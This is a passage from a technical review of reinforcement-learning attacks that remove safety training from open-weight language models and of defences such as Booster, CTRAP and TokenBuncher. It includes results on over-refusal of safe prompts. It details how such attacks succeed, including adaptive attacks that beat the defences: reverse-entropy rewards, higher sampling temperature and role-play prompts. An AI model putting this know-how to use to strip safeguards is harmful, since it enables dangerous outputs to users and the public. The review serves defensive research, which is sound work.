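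The paper describes the SFT dataset as the same 4,000 questions in one place and as 15,000 question-and-answer pairs in another. The reported 500 training steps fit the smaller number, since two passes over 4,000 examples in batches of 16 take 500 steps. There is also a large gap between the lowest and middle SFT rates, and a rate in between might have given a better trade-off on the Qwen models. This could narrow RL's advantage, though SFT would have to improve a great deal on both harmfulness and maths to remove it.

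The pattern held when Feng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.64% on StrongREJECT and 87.80% on GSM8K, compared with 63.58% and 49.60% for the better of two SFT runs on maths. GRPO also raised Qwen2.5-14B's StrongREJECT score from 0.96% to 78.91%.

### Other attacks on undefended models

Liu and colleagues attacked five models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using GRPO and 64 harmful prompts. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. On two sets of harmful requests that were not in the training data, the success rate averaged about 96%, compared with about 85% for SFT.

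One of the five models, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama-8B, had no dedicated safety training and already gave the most harmful kind of answer to between 24% and 34% of requests before RL, so it provides little evidence of how well RL removes safeguards. The other four gave such answers to 10% or less of requests before RL and to between about 90% and 99.6% after it.

SFT did less consistent damage than in the earlier comparison. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on three tasks, one of them GSM8K. Harmful SFT lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 78.28% to 66.13%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 87.93% to 87.73%. RL slightly raised both models' accuracy. RL lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by nearly six points, but SFT lowered it by more than 13.

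Liu and colleagues also tried to repair an attacked Llama-3 model by reversing the reward, so that refusals scored highest. The attack success rate barely changed, from 96.86% to 96.48%, while accuracy fell from 80.93% to 52.90%. The same treatment cut the attack success rate from 29.05% to 0.36% on the DeepSeek model that had never had safety training. They conclude that safety training is hard to restore once it has been broken in this way. A simpler explanation is that the attacked Llama model hardly ever refused, so RL had almost no refusals to reinforce. An attacker faces the same obstacle with a model that hardly ever complies.

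In an earlier study, *Fight Fire with Fire*, Cao (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B with GRPO, using requests about biochemical hazards and cybercrime. Harmfulness rose quickly, from between 0 and 2 to between 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 within 50 steps. In one example, the model refused a request to break into a WiFi network at step 1, gave evasive advice at step 10 and complied at step 20. However, the same model supplied both the reward and the harmfulness scores. The scores may therefore overstate the increase, because RL can raise a score without producing what the score is meant to measure. Feng and colleagues report seeing this in extreme cases and used different models for reward and evaluation.

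In the most recent experiment, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, ran harmful RL on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Tinker, a commercial service. A judge model's average harmfulness score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 79.20 on HarmBench and from 0.17 to 67.69 on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. On BeaverTails, the source of the training prompts, it rose from 5.34 to 53.00. The attacked model also helped with a type of software exploit that the researchers could not find in the training prompts.

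These studies used different prompts, rewards and judges, and models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They leave little doubt that RL can remove ordinary safety training. The evidence that it works better than SFT is also fairly good, but the size of the advantage depends on the SFT data and settings.

### Why RL preserves other abilities

Liu and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the model's outputs from the original model's. On harmful prompts, the KL divergence was 0.03 after RL and 0.18 after SFT. On ordinary prompts, it was 0.02 after RL and 0.13 after SFT.

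It may seem odd that a model can go from refusing almost everything to refusing almost nothing with a divergence of only 0.03. The number makes sense if it is an average per token, which it presumably is. Suppose training raises the share of compliant answers from $p$ to $q$. Whatever the training method, the divergence over a whole response must be at least

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

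For a rise from 2% to 97%, roughly what RL produced in Llama-3-8B, this minimum is about 3.7, or less than 0.02 per token over a 200-token answer. On these assumptions, the RL model's 0.03 per token adds up to 6, a little more than the minimum, while the SFT model's 0.18 per token adds up to 36, about ten times the minimum.

Training would reach the minimum if it made the model comply more often and changed nothing else about its answers. RL comes close because it reinforces compliant answers that the model already writes. SFT also has to teach the model the wording, length and level of detail of answers from another source. In the SFT attacks by Liu and colleagues, the answers came from a different model, an uncensored version of Gemma 3. Some of what the model learns from these answers may carry over to ordinary tasks, which would explain why SFT also changed the outputs more on ordinary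 prompts.

This fits the link that Shenfeld and colleagues found between divergence and forgetting in harmless training. RL needed several probability peaks in the simulations in *Retaining by Doing*, and a safety-trained model has something similar. On harmful prompts, it has a large peak for refusals and a small one for compliance, and RL can shift probability from refusal to compliance.

If the explanation is right, SFT should do less damage when there is less foreign text to learn. This may be why 64 examples did almost no damage to Qwen2.5-7B in the study by Liu and colleagues, whereas the larger BeaverTails attack lowered its GSM8K score by 56 points at the middle learning rate. The amount of training could also matter, since Feng and colleagues ran RL for 100 steps at the lowest of the SFT learning rates, but SFT for 500 steps. Their comparison matches computing time but not the number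 or size of the updates, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from training on the model's own answers.

### Four defences against four RL algorithms

Feng and colleagues next applied four defences designed for SFT (RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM) to the same three models, and attacked each defended model with four RL algorithms. Two of these were PPO and GRPO. A third, RLOO, gives each response in a group of $G$ an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others:

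$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} r_j$$

Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. The fourth algorithm, REINFORCE++, samples one response per prompt and normalises the rewards across the whole batch.

| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful score on HarmBench | No attack | PPO | GRPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.75% | 42.75% | 45.00% | 45.50% | 44.25% |
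| RepNoise | 6.00% | 46.75% | 48.50% | 43.75% | 49.00% |
| CTRAP | 1.00% | 43.00% | 34.50% | 26.75% | 37.50% |
| Booster | 0.50% | 47.25% | 38.25% | 32.50% | 37.75% |
| SEAM | 9.75% | 40.50% | 42.50% | 39.25% | 35.25% |

A score near 45% on 400 requests has a standard error of about 2.5 points from chance alone. The GRPO results are therefore no real evidence that RepNoise (48.50%) made the model easier to attack or that SEAM (42.50%) protected it. CTRAP's 34.50% is low enough to suggest that it had some effect, and Booster's 38.25% is borderline.

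The best result in the table is CTRAP's under RLOO, where the harmful score was 26.75% instead of 45.50%. CTRAP also did better under RLOO than under the other algorithms on the two other models. One possible reason is that RLOO, unlike GRPO, does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven answers in a group of eight score 0 and one scores 0.1, that answer has an advantage of 0.1 under RLOO and about 2.65 under GRPO. A defended model that mostly refuses may therefore learn more slowly under RLOO. RLOO was also the weakest attack on all three undefended models when measured on StrongREJECT.

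An attacker with the weights can try all four algorithms, not just RLOO, and keep the most harmful model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the highest HarmBench score is 45.50% with no defence, 49.00% with RepNoise, 43.00% with CTRAP, 47.25% with Booster and 42.50% with SEAM. By this standard, none of the defences made a clear difference. Booster looks slightly more effective on StrongREJECT, where its highest score is 70.93%, compared with 79.87% for the undefended model.

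The protection also disappeared quickly. Feng and colleagues tracked harmfulness during training on the two Qwen models and report that all four defences stopped working within 50 steps, which took about 25 minutes on two H200s for the 7B model. To save computation, they measured harmfulness on the rollouts rather than on HarmBench or StrongREJECT. The measurement therefore covers only BeaverTails questions, although most of these were probably new to the model when it answered them, since 50 steps at 32 questions per step would use only 1,600 of the 4,000.

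The defended models rarely complied before the attack, but they did not hold out as long as one might have expected. The moderation model flagged only 0.50% of the Booster model's initial answers to HarmBench. However, the judge gave the same answers an average usefulness of 1.00 out of 10, so at least a tenth of them must have scored above zero. Because the reward model gave continuous scores, the attacker may have had many more partly compliant answers to reinforce than the harmful score suggests.

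### What the defences cost

All four defences made Qwen2.5-7B worse at ordinary tasks before anyone attacked it. Feng and colleagues measured this on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines. They also used XSTest, which includes safe prompts that an overcautious model may refuse.

| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K before attack | MMLU-Pro before attack | Safe prompts answered before attack | WMDP-evil before attack | WMDP-evil after GRPO |
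|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.40% | 57.24% | 98.40% | 14.95% | 65.37% |
| RepNoise | 77.00% | 50.24% | 44.40% | 11.00% | 62.33% |
| CTRAP | 60.20% | 27.56% | 80.00% | 7.51% | 53.40% |
| Booster | 69.00% | 44.17% | 75.60% | 4.53% | 38.51% |
| SEAM | 36.40% | 47.13% | 59.60% | 14.43% | 53.33% |

The RepNoise model refused more than half of the safe prompts, yet after the attack it was about as harmful as the undefended model. These versions fail both the stability and resistance conditions.

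CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make a model useless once it is attacked. But after GRPO, both models answered more than half of the hazardous questions correctly, up from 7.51% and 14.43% before the attack. Any collapse was too mild to prevent this. RL may have failed to set off the traps because it needs to move the model only a small distance. The judge rated the usefulness of the attacked CTRAP model's HarmBench answers at 6.04 out of 10, compared with 9.04 for the undefended model's, but CTRAP had already reduced the model's general ability before the attack.

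Booster had the most success on WMDP-evil. After GRPO, the protected 7B model scored 38.51% and the protected 3B model 22.72%, compared with 65.37% and 49.97% without a defence. The 3B result is below the 25% expected from guessing.

General damage does not seem to account for this. Booster lowered the 3B model's MMLU-Pro score from 44.87% to 30.35%, but CTRAP lowered it further, to 19.49%, and the CTRAP model still scored 38.06% on WMDP-evil after GRPO. The same ordering appears on the 7B model. Booster therefore seems to have had an effect more specific to hazardous questions. The scores do not show whether it removed knowledge, left some refusals in place or made the model worse at giving its answer in the required form. Testing the attacked model on the original WMDP questions, which give it little reason to refuse, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

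### Whether the weakness is specific to RL

Feng and colleagues ran this comparison while proposing their own defence, TokenBuncher, and used the default settings for the other four. The drop from 89.40% to 36.40% on GSM8K suggests that SEAM's defaults did not suit Qwen2.5-7B. A developer would try other settings before releasing such a model. Better settings could reduce the damage to ordinary abilities, but they might not improve resistance to RL.

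The models in the defence comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, and each score appears to come from a single run. Feng and colleagues also left out TAR, whose biology version is more likely than most defences to resist RL.

A more basic gap is the lack of an SFT control. Feng and colleagues rely on earlier papers for the claim that the four defences work against SFT, and their tables include no SFT attacks on these defended models. Without them, readers cannot tell whether a defence failed because the attacker used RL or would also have failed against SFT.

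There is some evidence that Booster works against SFT. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that alter a model's weights, tested it on Llama-2-7B. After an SFT attack with LoRA, the undefended model scored 0.18 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT and the Booster model scored 0.03. But 0.18 is low for an undefended model after an attack, so the attack was mild.

The results differ for longer SFT attacks. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences, including Booster and CTRAP, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for three passes, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. At the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's StrongREJECT score.

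A defence called VAA kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. Some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues chose the settings for four of the defences by testing for both safety and capability, so poor default settings cannot explain all of the failures. But for Booster and CTRAP, they used the final version from training.

These results make the failures under RL less surprising. Booster and CTRAP can also fail against an attacker who keeps training with plain SFT, so their failure against RL may not be due to anything specific to RL.

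Liu and colleagues tested one such defence, T-Vaccine, against both SFT and RL attacks. T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that disturbs only the layers most important for safety. When the attacker trained on the 64 harmful prompts, T-Vaccine reduced the success rate of SFT by 14.68% and that of RL by 6.70%. With a mixture of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, the success rate of SFT fell by 5.98%, but that of RL rose by 0.80%. They also tested SafeLoRA, which repairs the model after fine-tuning. At its stronger setting, it lowered the average harmfulness rating by about the same amount after SFT (1.69 points) and RL (1.63 points).

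T-Vaccine appears to work less well against RL than against SFT, but it was not very effective against SFT either. The SFT attack succeeded about 84% of the time on undefended Llama-3-8B, so a reduction of 14.68% would still leave it succeeding about 70% of the time. With T-Vaccine, RL would still succeed about 90% of the time. If the other defences behave similarly, they fail under RL mostly because they don't resist further training well in general, and less because of RL itself.

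## Defences designed against reinforcement learning

Two defences, Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher, target how RL learns instead of simulating an SFT attack. RL learns only from differences in reward among the responses it samples. If every response to a harmful prompt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward part of the update leaves the model unchanged.

If a model complies with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains at least one compliant response with probability

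$$1-(1-p)^G$$

If each response has a probability of $p = 0.01$ of not being a refusal, the chance that a group contains at least one non-refusal is 3.9% with four responses and 14.9% with 16. An attacker who uses 32 prompts per step and groups of four would get slightly more than one such group per step on average, which is enough to start learning. For $p = 0.000001$, the chances are 0.0004% and 0.0016%, so almost every group contains only refusals.

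Even then, the defence only increases the compute the attack needs. If one response in a million is compliant, the attacker needs a million rollouts on average to see one. The GRPO attack that Feng and colleagues ran on Qwen2.5-7B used 128 rollouts per step and took about 1.7 processor-hours for 100 steps. At that speed, a million rollouts would take about 7,800 steps and 130 processor-hours. By comparison, Feng and colleagues list 500 to 2,560 processor-hours for published projects that turned base models into instruction-following ones. An attacker with a moderate budget could therefore afford to keep sampling until the first compliant response, though one response might not change the model much.

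### Reward Neutralization

Cao trains a model to give refusals so short and uninformative that an attacker has nothing to reward. A long refusal that explains why a chemical is dangerous might otherwise score slightly higher for harmfulness than a short one, and the attacker's RL could build on that difference. The defender uses GRPO with a reward that is highest for a bare refusal. Explanations, technical details and other elaborations lower the reward, even if the model still refuses.

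Cao trained separately on biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with 60 to 80 prompts for each domain and at most 120 training iterations. The defensive reward levelled off after about 60 to 80 steps.

The theory behind the method claims more than it needs to. Cao wants the expected reward to be low and roughly constant for every harmful prompt and every reward function the attacker might choose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_{\text{attack}}(x,y)\big] \approx \text{constant (low)}$$

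This can't hold for every reward function, because an attacker could give a high reward to the refusal itself. To stop RL, the defence must make responses within the same group earn equal rewards. A low expected reward is not enough. If one response in 100 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the expected reward is only 0.01, but RL can still reinforce the rewarded response.

To test the method, Cao attacked both defended and standard versions of three models with 200 steps of GRPO, using 20 new prompts per domain and 16 responses per prompt. A judge model scored harmfulness and technical detail from 0 to 10.

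| Model | Before attack | Step 20 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 0.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, defended | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, defended | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, standard | 0.3 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B, defended | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

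The defence kept Ministral's score at zero throughout and Llama's at or below 2.0. The Qwen result is less reassuring, since the defended model's score rose from 0.1 at step 50 to 2.0 at step 200. The standard Qwen model also became harmful more slowly than the other two standard models. A longer attack would show whether the defended Qwen model's score had levelled off or was only rising later than the standard model's.

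The reward came from the same judge. This makes the defended models' results a little more convincing, because 200 steps of training directly on the judge's score did not raise it above 2.

However, the attack may have damaged the defended models. After 185 steps, one answered a request about making a toxic gas with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." Cao presents this as a concise refusal, but it is meaningless. The standard model's answer to the same prompt was also close to gibberish, so the attack settings may have been too aggressive for either model to remain useful.

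Cao did not measure ordinary ability before or after the attack, so stability and trainability remain untested. Cao also did not check whether the defended models refuse harmless requests, which is a particular concern because the defence rewards short refusals and the described training data contains no harmless prompts. The evaluation used only one RL algorithm, and Cao did not compare the defence with others. The evaluation covered only two domains, with 20 prompts in each, so it gives little evidence about other kinds of harm, and Cao describes the protection as domain-specific.

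### Nearly equal rewards

Reward Neutralization is also sensitive to very small differences in reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes their scale. If four refusals earn 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, their advantages are about $-0.58$, $1.73$, $-0.58$ and $-0.58$, the same as for rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Making rewards nearly equal is therefore not enough to make the update small.

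This helps the attacker only if the small differences tend to favour compliance. Updates from different groups will add up if the scorer consistently gives higher marks to refusals that contain a little information, but they will mostly cancel if it gives equivalent refusals slightly different marks at random. Amplified noise might also push a model towards odd text, which may be why Cao's defended model produced a meaningless fragment.

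How well Reward Neutralization works could depend heavily on the scorer. Cao's examples use whole-number scores, so bare refusals can easily tie at zero. The reward model that Feng and colleagues used for their attacks gives continuous scores, which makes exact ties between differently worded refusals unlikely. Cao did not test the defence against a continuous scorer.

RLOO keeps the scale of the rewards, so it would give the second of the four refusals an advantage of only 0.01. But an attacker can choose GRPO, which amplifies small differences in reward, so the defender has to plan for it.

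It would be safer to make the responses themselves identical. If a model always gives the same refusal to a prompt, a deterministic scoring function gives every copy the same reward. TokenBuncher tries to make responses identical by reducing the model's entropy on harmful prompts.

### The entropy bound

For a model $\pi$ that gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, entropy is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

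The entropy of the model's responses is zero when the model always gives the same response. In the toy case with one refusal and one compliant response, it is 0.056 nats when $p = 0.01$ and 0.000015 nats when $p = 0.000001$.

Feng and colleagues prove that low entropy limits the size of the policy gradient, including the KL penalty:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\| \le L\,(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)\,\sqrt{\bar H}$$

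Here $\bar H$ is the entropy averaged over the attacker's prompts, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward, and $L$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. The constant $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, and $\kappa$ limits how far any response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model.

The proof starts with the gradient for the logits, which is an average of each response's reward, adjusted for the KL penalty, times the vector $e_y-\pi$. The vector $e_y$ has a 1 for the sampled response and a 0 for every other response. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this average is at most

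$$(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)\sqrt{1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2}$$

The sum $\sum_y\pi(y)^2$ is the probability that two independent samples are the same response. The expression under the square root is therefore the probability that they differ, and RL can learn only when samples differ. Feng and colleagues show that this probability is at most $1-e^{-H}$, which is at most $H$. Multiplying by $L$ turns the bound on the logit gradient into a bound on the weight gradient.

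In the toy case, the bound is correct but loose. If the weights are the two logits, the KL penalty is zero, and compliance earns a reward of 1, then the gradient has a length of 0.014 when $p = 0.01$. The bound is 0.24, about 17 times as large. When $p = 0.000001$, the bound is about 2,700 times the gradient's length. Low entropy can therefore slow RL much more than the theorem guarantees.

The argument still holds when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the average squared advantage in a group is 1 if the rewards differ and 0 if they are all equal. Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over response length, the same proof works with $R_{\max}+\beta\kappa$ replaced by 1. Very similar rewards can still produce a full-sized GRPO update, but the expected update must be small if the model nearly always gives the same response.

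The guarantee applies only to the gradient at the model's current weights, however, so it does not rule out a series of small updates that gradually raise the entropy. Adam makes this more of a concern because its rescaling can turn small but consistent gradients into steps of ordinary size.

The entropy must also be low on the attacker's prompts, which the defender does not have. The theorem does not help if low entropy on the defender's prompts fails to generalise to other prompts.

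The theorem also doesn't match the training method, because it uses the entropy of whole responses, whereas TokenBuncher reduces the average entropy per token. The entropy of a whole response is roughly the sum over its tokens. At an average of 0.001 per token, a 200-token answer has a total entropy of 0.2, whose square root is 0.45, which is not especially small. A 20-token refusal has a total entropy of 0.02, whose square root is 0.14, so the bound is more useful when refusals are short.

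The proof assumes that the model being trained generates the responses, so it gives no guarantee against SFT or DPO, where the attacker supplies them.

### From entropy minimisation to TokenBuncher

Feng and colleagues got the idea for their defence from ordinary RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on school maths for 1,000 steps and found that the entropy of its answers fell as its accuracy rose. They reasoned that a defender could "use up" the model's entropy on harmful prompts before release, leaving an attacker with little variation to exploit.

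Their initial version, direct entropy minimisation, uses the average entropy per token as a loss on harmful prompts. It gave limited protection. After a GRPO attack, the defended 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harmful score of 40.50% on HarmBench and 42.49% on StrongREJECT, compared with 45.00% and 78.59% without the defence. It also answered 56.44% of the hazardous questions in WMDP-evil correctly, compared with 65.34%.

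The low entropy had not spread to all of the attacker's prompts. Feng and colleagues found that most responses earned low rewards during the first ten attack steps on the 3-billion-parameter model, but a noticeable share earned positive ones. GRPO could reinforce those responses and make the model comply more often.

TokenBuncher instead uses negative entropy as an RL reward. For each harmful prompt, the model writes four responses, and GRPO reinforces those with the lowest average entropy per token. Feng and colleagues argue that RL generalises better because it explores more responses, including rare ones.

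Another likely reason is that the RL version compares responses. Direct entropy minimisation makes the model more certain of whatever it has written, including harmful answers. When GRPO compares a stock refusal with a detailed answer, the refusal will usually have lower entropy because its wording is more predictable, so the reward should favour it even though refusal is not an explicit part of the reward. In the published examples, the original model gives long refusals tailored to each question, while the TokenBuncher model gives nearly the same stock sentence each time. TokenBuncher therefore produces behaviour similar to what Cao rewards directly.

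To avoid reducing entropy everywhere, the defender also trains on harmless prompts with a reward that discourages changes from the original model:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\bar H(y\mid x) & \text{for harmful prompts}\\[2pt]-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) & \text{for harmless prompts}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar H(y\mid x)$ is the average entropy per token of response $y$. Feng and colleagues used 10,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 800 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The prompts for their main attack also came from the BeaverTails training data, so it tests generalisation only to similar prompts.

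### The Token Noiser

Reducing entropy leaves a weakness in the tokens that the model rarely chooses. Suppose a model begins its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" in 99.99% of cases, because it is about to refuse. "Sure", which would begin a harmful answer, is the next most likely token at 0.008%, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.002%. If an attacker pushes "I" down to 50% without changing the relative probabilities of the others, "Sure" will rise to 40%.

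The Token Noiser is an extra loss that changes this order. At each position in the response, let $y^*_t$ be the refusal token. The defender trains the model towards a target that gives this token a probability of $1-\lambda$ and divides $\lambda$ randomly among all the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TN}} = -\sum_t\Big[(1-\lambda)\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \lambda\sum_{v\ne y^*_t}\tilde z_v\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

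The shares $\tilde z_v$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

They draw new random numbers at each step, so every alternative token gets the same average share over many draws. The loss should therefore make the alternatives roughly equally likely, much like label smoothing, a standard training technique, although they describe the effect as injecting unpredictable noise. In the example, "Sure" would lose its advantage over the other alternatives. If the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens and an attacker pushed "I" down to 50%, "Sure" would have a probability of only about 0.0003%. Most samples that did not start with "I" would start with a random token.

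The Noiser works against the entropy reward. A model that matched the target exactly would have an entropy of about 0.17 per token, much higher than if it always chose the refusal token. Its refusals would also sometimes contain random tokens. The evaluation excludes very unlikely tokens, as many ordinary applications do, but the attack rollouts do not, so the random tokens can appear there.

Because the two aims conflict, Feng and colleagues alternate between them. They train with only the entropy reward for the first eighth of the run, then switch between it and the Noiser at every step. Their 200-step run therefore has 113 steps with the entropy reward and 87 with the Noiser. The Noiser skips the harmless prompts.

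### Results

Feng and colleagues attacked TokenBuncher with the same four RL algorithms used against the older defences. The table gives the highest harmful score from any of the four and each model's performance before the attack.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench after attack, undefended | 47.75% | 45.50% | 56.50% |
| HarmBench after attack, TokenBuncher | 0.75% | 1.25% | 1.00% |
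| StrongREJECT after attack, undefended | 79.23% | 79.87% | 86.27% |
| StrongREJECT after attack, TokenBuncher | 0.96% | 1.28% | 1.92% |
| GSM8K before attack, undefended | 81.00% | 89.40% | 73.00% |
| GSM8K before attack, TokenBuncher | 82.80% | 87.60% | 72.00% |
| MMLU-Pro before attack, undefended | 44.87% | 57.24% | 42.55% |
| MMLU-Pro before attack, TokenBuncher | 43.25% | 56.11% | 43.75% |
| Safe prompts answered before attack, undefended | 90.80% | 98.40% | 96.80% |
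| Safe prompts answered before attack, TokenBuncher | 88.40% | 96.00% | 93.60% |

These results are far better than those of the four SFT defences in the same study. The individual results give an average harmful score of about 0.6% after an attack, although the paper's text gives 0.28%. Accuracy on WMDP-evil fell after every attack on all three models, and none of the attacked models scored above 10.74%.

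The 3-billion-parameter model showed a small weakness on the judge's usefulness scale of 0 to 10. Its average on HarmBench rose from 1.29 before the attack to 2.62 after PPO. The averages for the two larger models stayed below 1.2.

TokenBuncher also meets the stability condition well in these tests. It changed the maths and general knowledge scores by less than three points. On creative writing tasks, where low entropy might cause repetitive answers, no average rating changed by more than 0.09 points. The share of safe prompts that the defended models answered fell by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points, a small increase in over-refusal.

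GRPO was similarly unsuccessful against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose harmful scores after the attack were 0% on HarmBench and 0.32% on StrongREJECT. On a DeepSeek reasoning model, TokenBuncher reduced the harmful score on HarmBench from 24.75% to 12.50% before any attack, and the score was 11.50% after GRPO. The defence therefore blocked the attack but did not make the model safe. This could happen if the model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time, refusing most prompts but answering a few harmfully. Each group of sampled answers would then vary too little for RL to learn much from, but the harmful answers would remain.

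To test whether the protected 3-billion-parameter model could still be trained, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless tasks. It learned a number puzzle through SFT and school maths through RL about as quickly as the original model. They also ran DPO for 2,500 steps on 10,000 harmless preference pairs, but did not report how well the model learned those preferences. A later harmful RL attack raised none of the three fine-tuned models above 0.64% on either benchmark, so ordinary fine-tuning does not seem to remove the protection, at least at this scale. The experiment did not test whether TokenBuncher can withstand harmful DPO.

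### What stops the attack

Attacking a model protected by TokenBuncher still changed it, but in ways that were of little use to the attacker. After GRPO, the protected 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 87.60% to 68.80%, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 56.11% to 45.06%. Its answers to harmful requests turned into broken refusals, random characters or fragments of other languages. TokenBuncher therefore does not work only by removing the gradient, which would have left the model almost unchanged.

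Feng and colleagues tested how much the Token Noiser contributes by removing it from the 7-billion-parameter version. They also designed an adaptive attack, reverse entropy, meant to undo the defence by adding the model's entropy to the harmfulness reward.

| Attack and defence | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, without Token Noiser | 1.25% | 2.24% | 89.00% | 46.67% |
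| GRPO, full TokenBuncher | 0.75% | 0.32% | 68.80% | 7.96% |
| Reverse entropy, without Token Noiser | 44.75% | 71.88% | 87.80% | 39.16% |
| Reverse entropy, full TokenBuncher | 0.20% | 1.60% | 58.40% | 6.60% |

As the theory predicts, the entropy reward alone prevented harmful answers under ordinary GRPO and preserved the model's maths ability. However, the model still answered 46.67% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly. Feng and colleagues give no score for this version before the attack, so the attack may not have caused all of those correct answers. Even so, the gap between the benchmarks means that low scores on open-ended requests do not show that a model will withhold hazardous knowledge in other formats.

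The reverse entropy attack defeated the entropy reward when it was used without the Noiser. The model became about as harmful as an undefended one and kept its maths ability. The gradient bound still held, but the attacker's objective led to weights with higher entropy, where the bound allows larger gradients. An attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to use this attack, so protection against such attackers comes from the Noiser. The Noiser succeeds only if damage to the model counts as a good outcome. The attacked model could still solve more than half of the maths problems, so it had not collapsed completely.

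### Other adaptive attacks

Most of the other tests changed the settings of the GRPO attack on the 7-billion-parameter model. One was the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common when it is raised. If one token is a million times as likely as another at a temperature of 1.0, it is only 10,000 times as likely at 1.5. Feng and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1.7, and the highest harmful score was 3.12%. At 1.7, random characters began to appear in the samples, as one would expect if a higher temperature makes both nonsense and compliance more likely.

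Increasing the group size from four to eight or 16 had no clear effect, with harmful scores between 0.96% and 1.60%. But memory limits forced the researchers to use fewer prompts as the groups grew, so each step still used 128 rollouts. At $p = 0.01$, 32 groups of four contain an average of 1.26 groups with a compliant response, and eight groups of 16 contain 1.19. The larger groups therefore made the attacker practically no more likely to find a compliant response. An attacker with more memory could use large groups and keep all 32 prompts.

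The 500-step attack is stronger evidence because it used 64,000 rollouts. The harmful scores were 1.25% on HarmBench and 1.92% on StrongREJECT, the same as after 200 steps. In another test, the attacker hid BeaverTails prompts among nine times as many maths problems, and harmful scores still stayed at or below 0.25% after PPO.

The defence was less effective against unfamiliar prompts. Feng and colleagues tested it with new attack prompts from Sorry-Bench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse. Plain questions and questions with slang or misspellings led to scores of at most 1.75%. Prompts that used role-play, invented scenarios or misrepresentation raised the scores to 13.50% on HarmBench and 14.06% on StrongREJECT.

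The HarmBench result may be worse than 13.50% suggests. The judge gave those answers an average usefulness of 5.32 out of 10, so at least 53% of them must have scored above zero. The unprotected model scored 4.20 before any attack and 9.04 after GRPO. The defence therefore still gave substantial protection, but the attack caused far more than a few isolated failures. Feng and colleagues did not run the same attack on an undefended model, so it is unknown how much harm the role-play prompts would have caused without the defence.

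They then added 10% of these unfamiliar prompts to the defender's data and trained for another 100 steps. The same attack now scored 0.50% and 0%. This repairs a known gap, which is useful to a developer with a large collection of prompts. It is less reassuring for a developer releasing weights, because the attacker can look for another gap when the developer can no longer retrain the model.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, found a similar problem with four other immunisation methods. Changing the harmful data, the way the attacker adapted the model or the model's starting point greatly weakened the protection. Their experiments used mainly image models and some language models, so they are only indirect evidence about TokenBuncher. But they suggest that a defence can easily become too closely matched to the attacks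 its designers used.

No outside group seems to have published an attempt to break TokenBuncher. Its designers tested it against more kinds of attack than Cao used on Reward Neutralization, but they chose the attacks themselves, and they warn that better attacks may appear.

### SFT before RL

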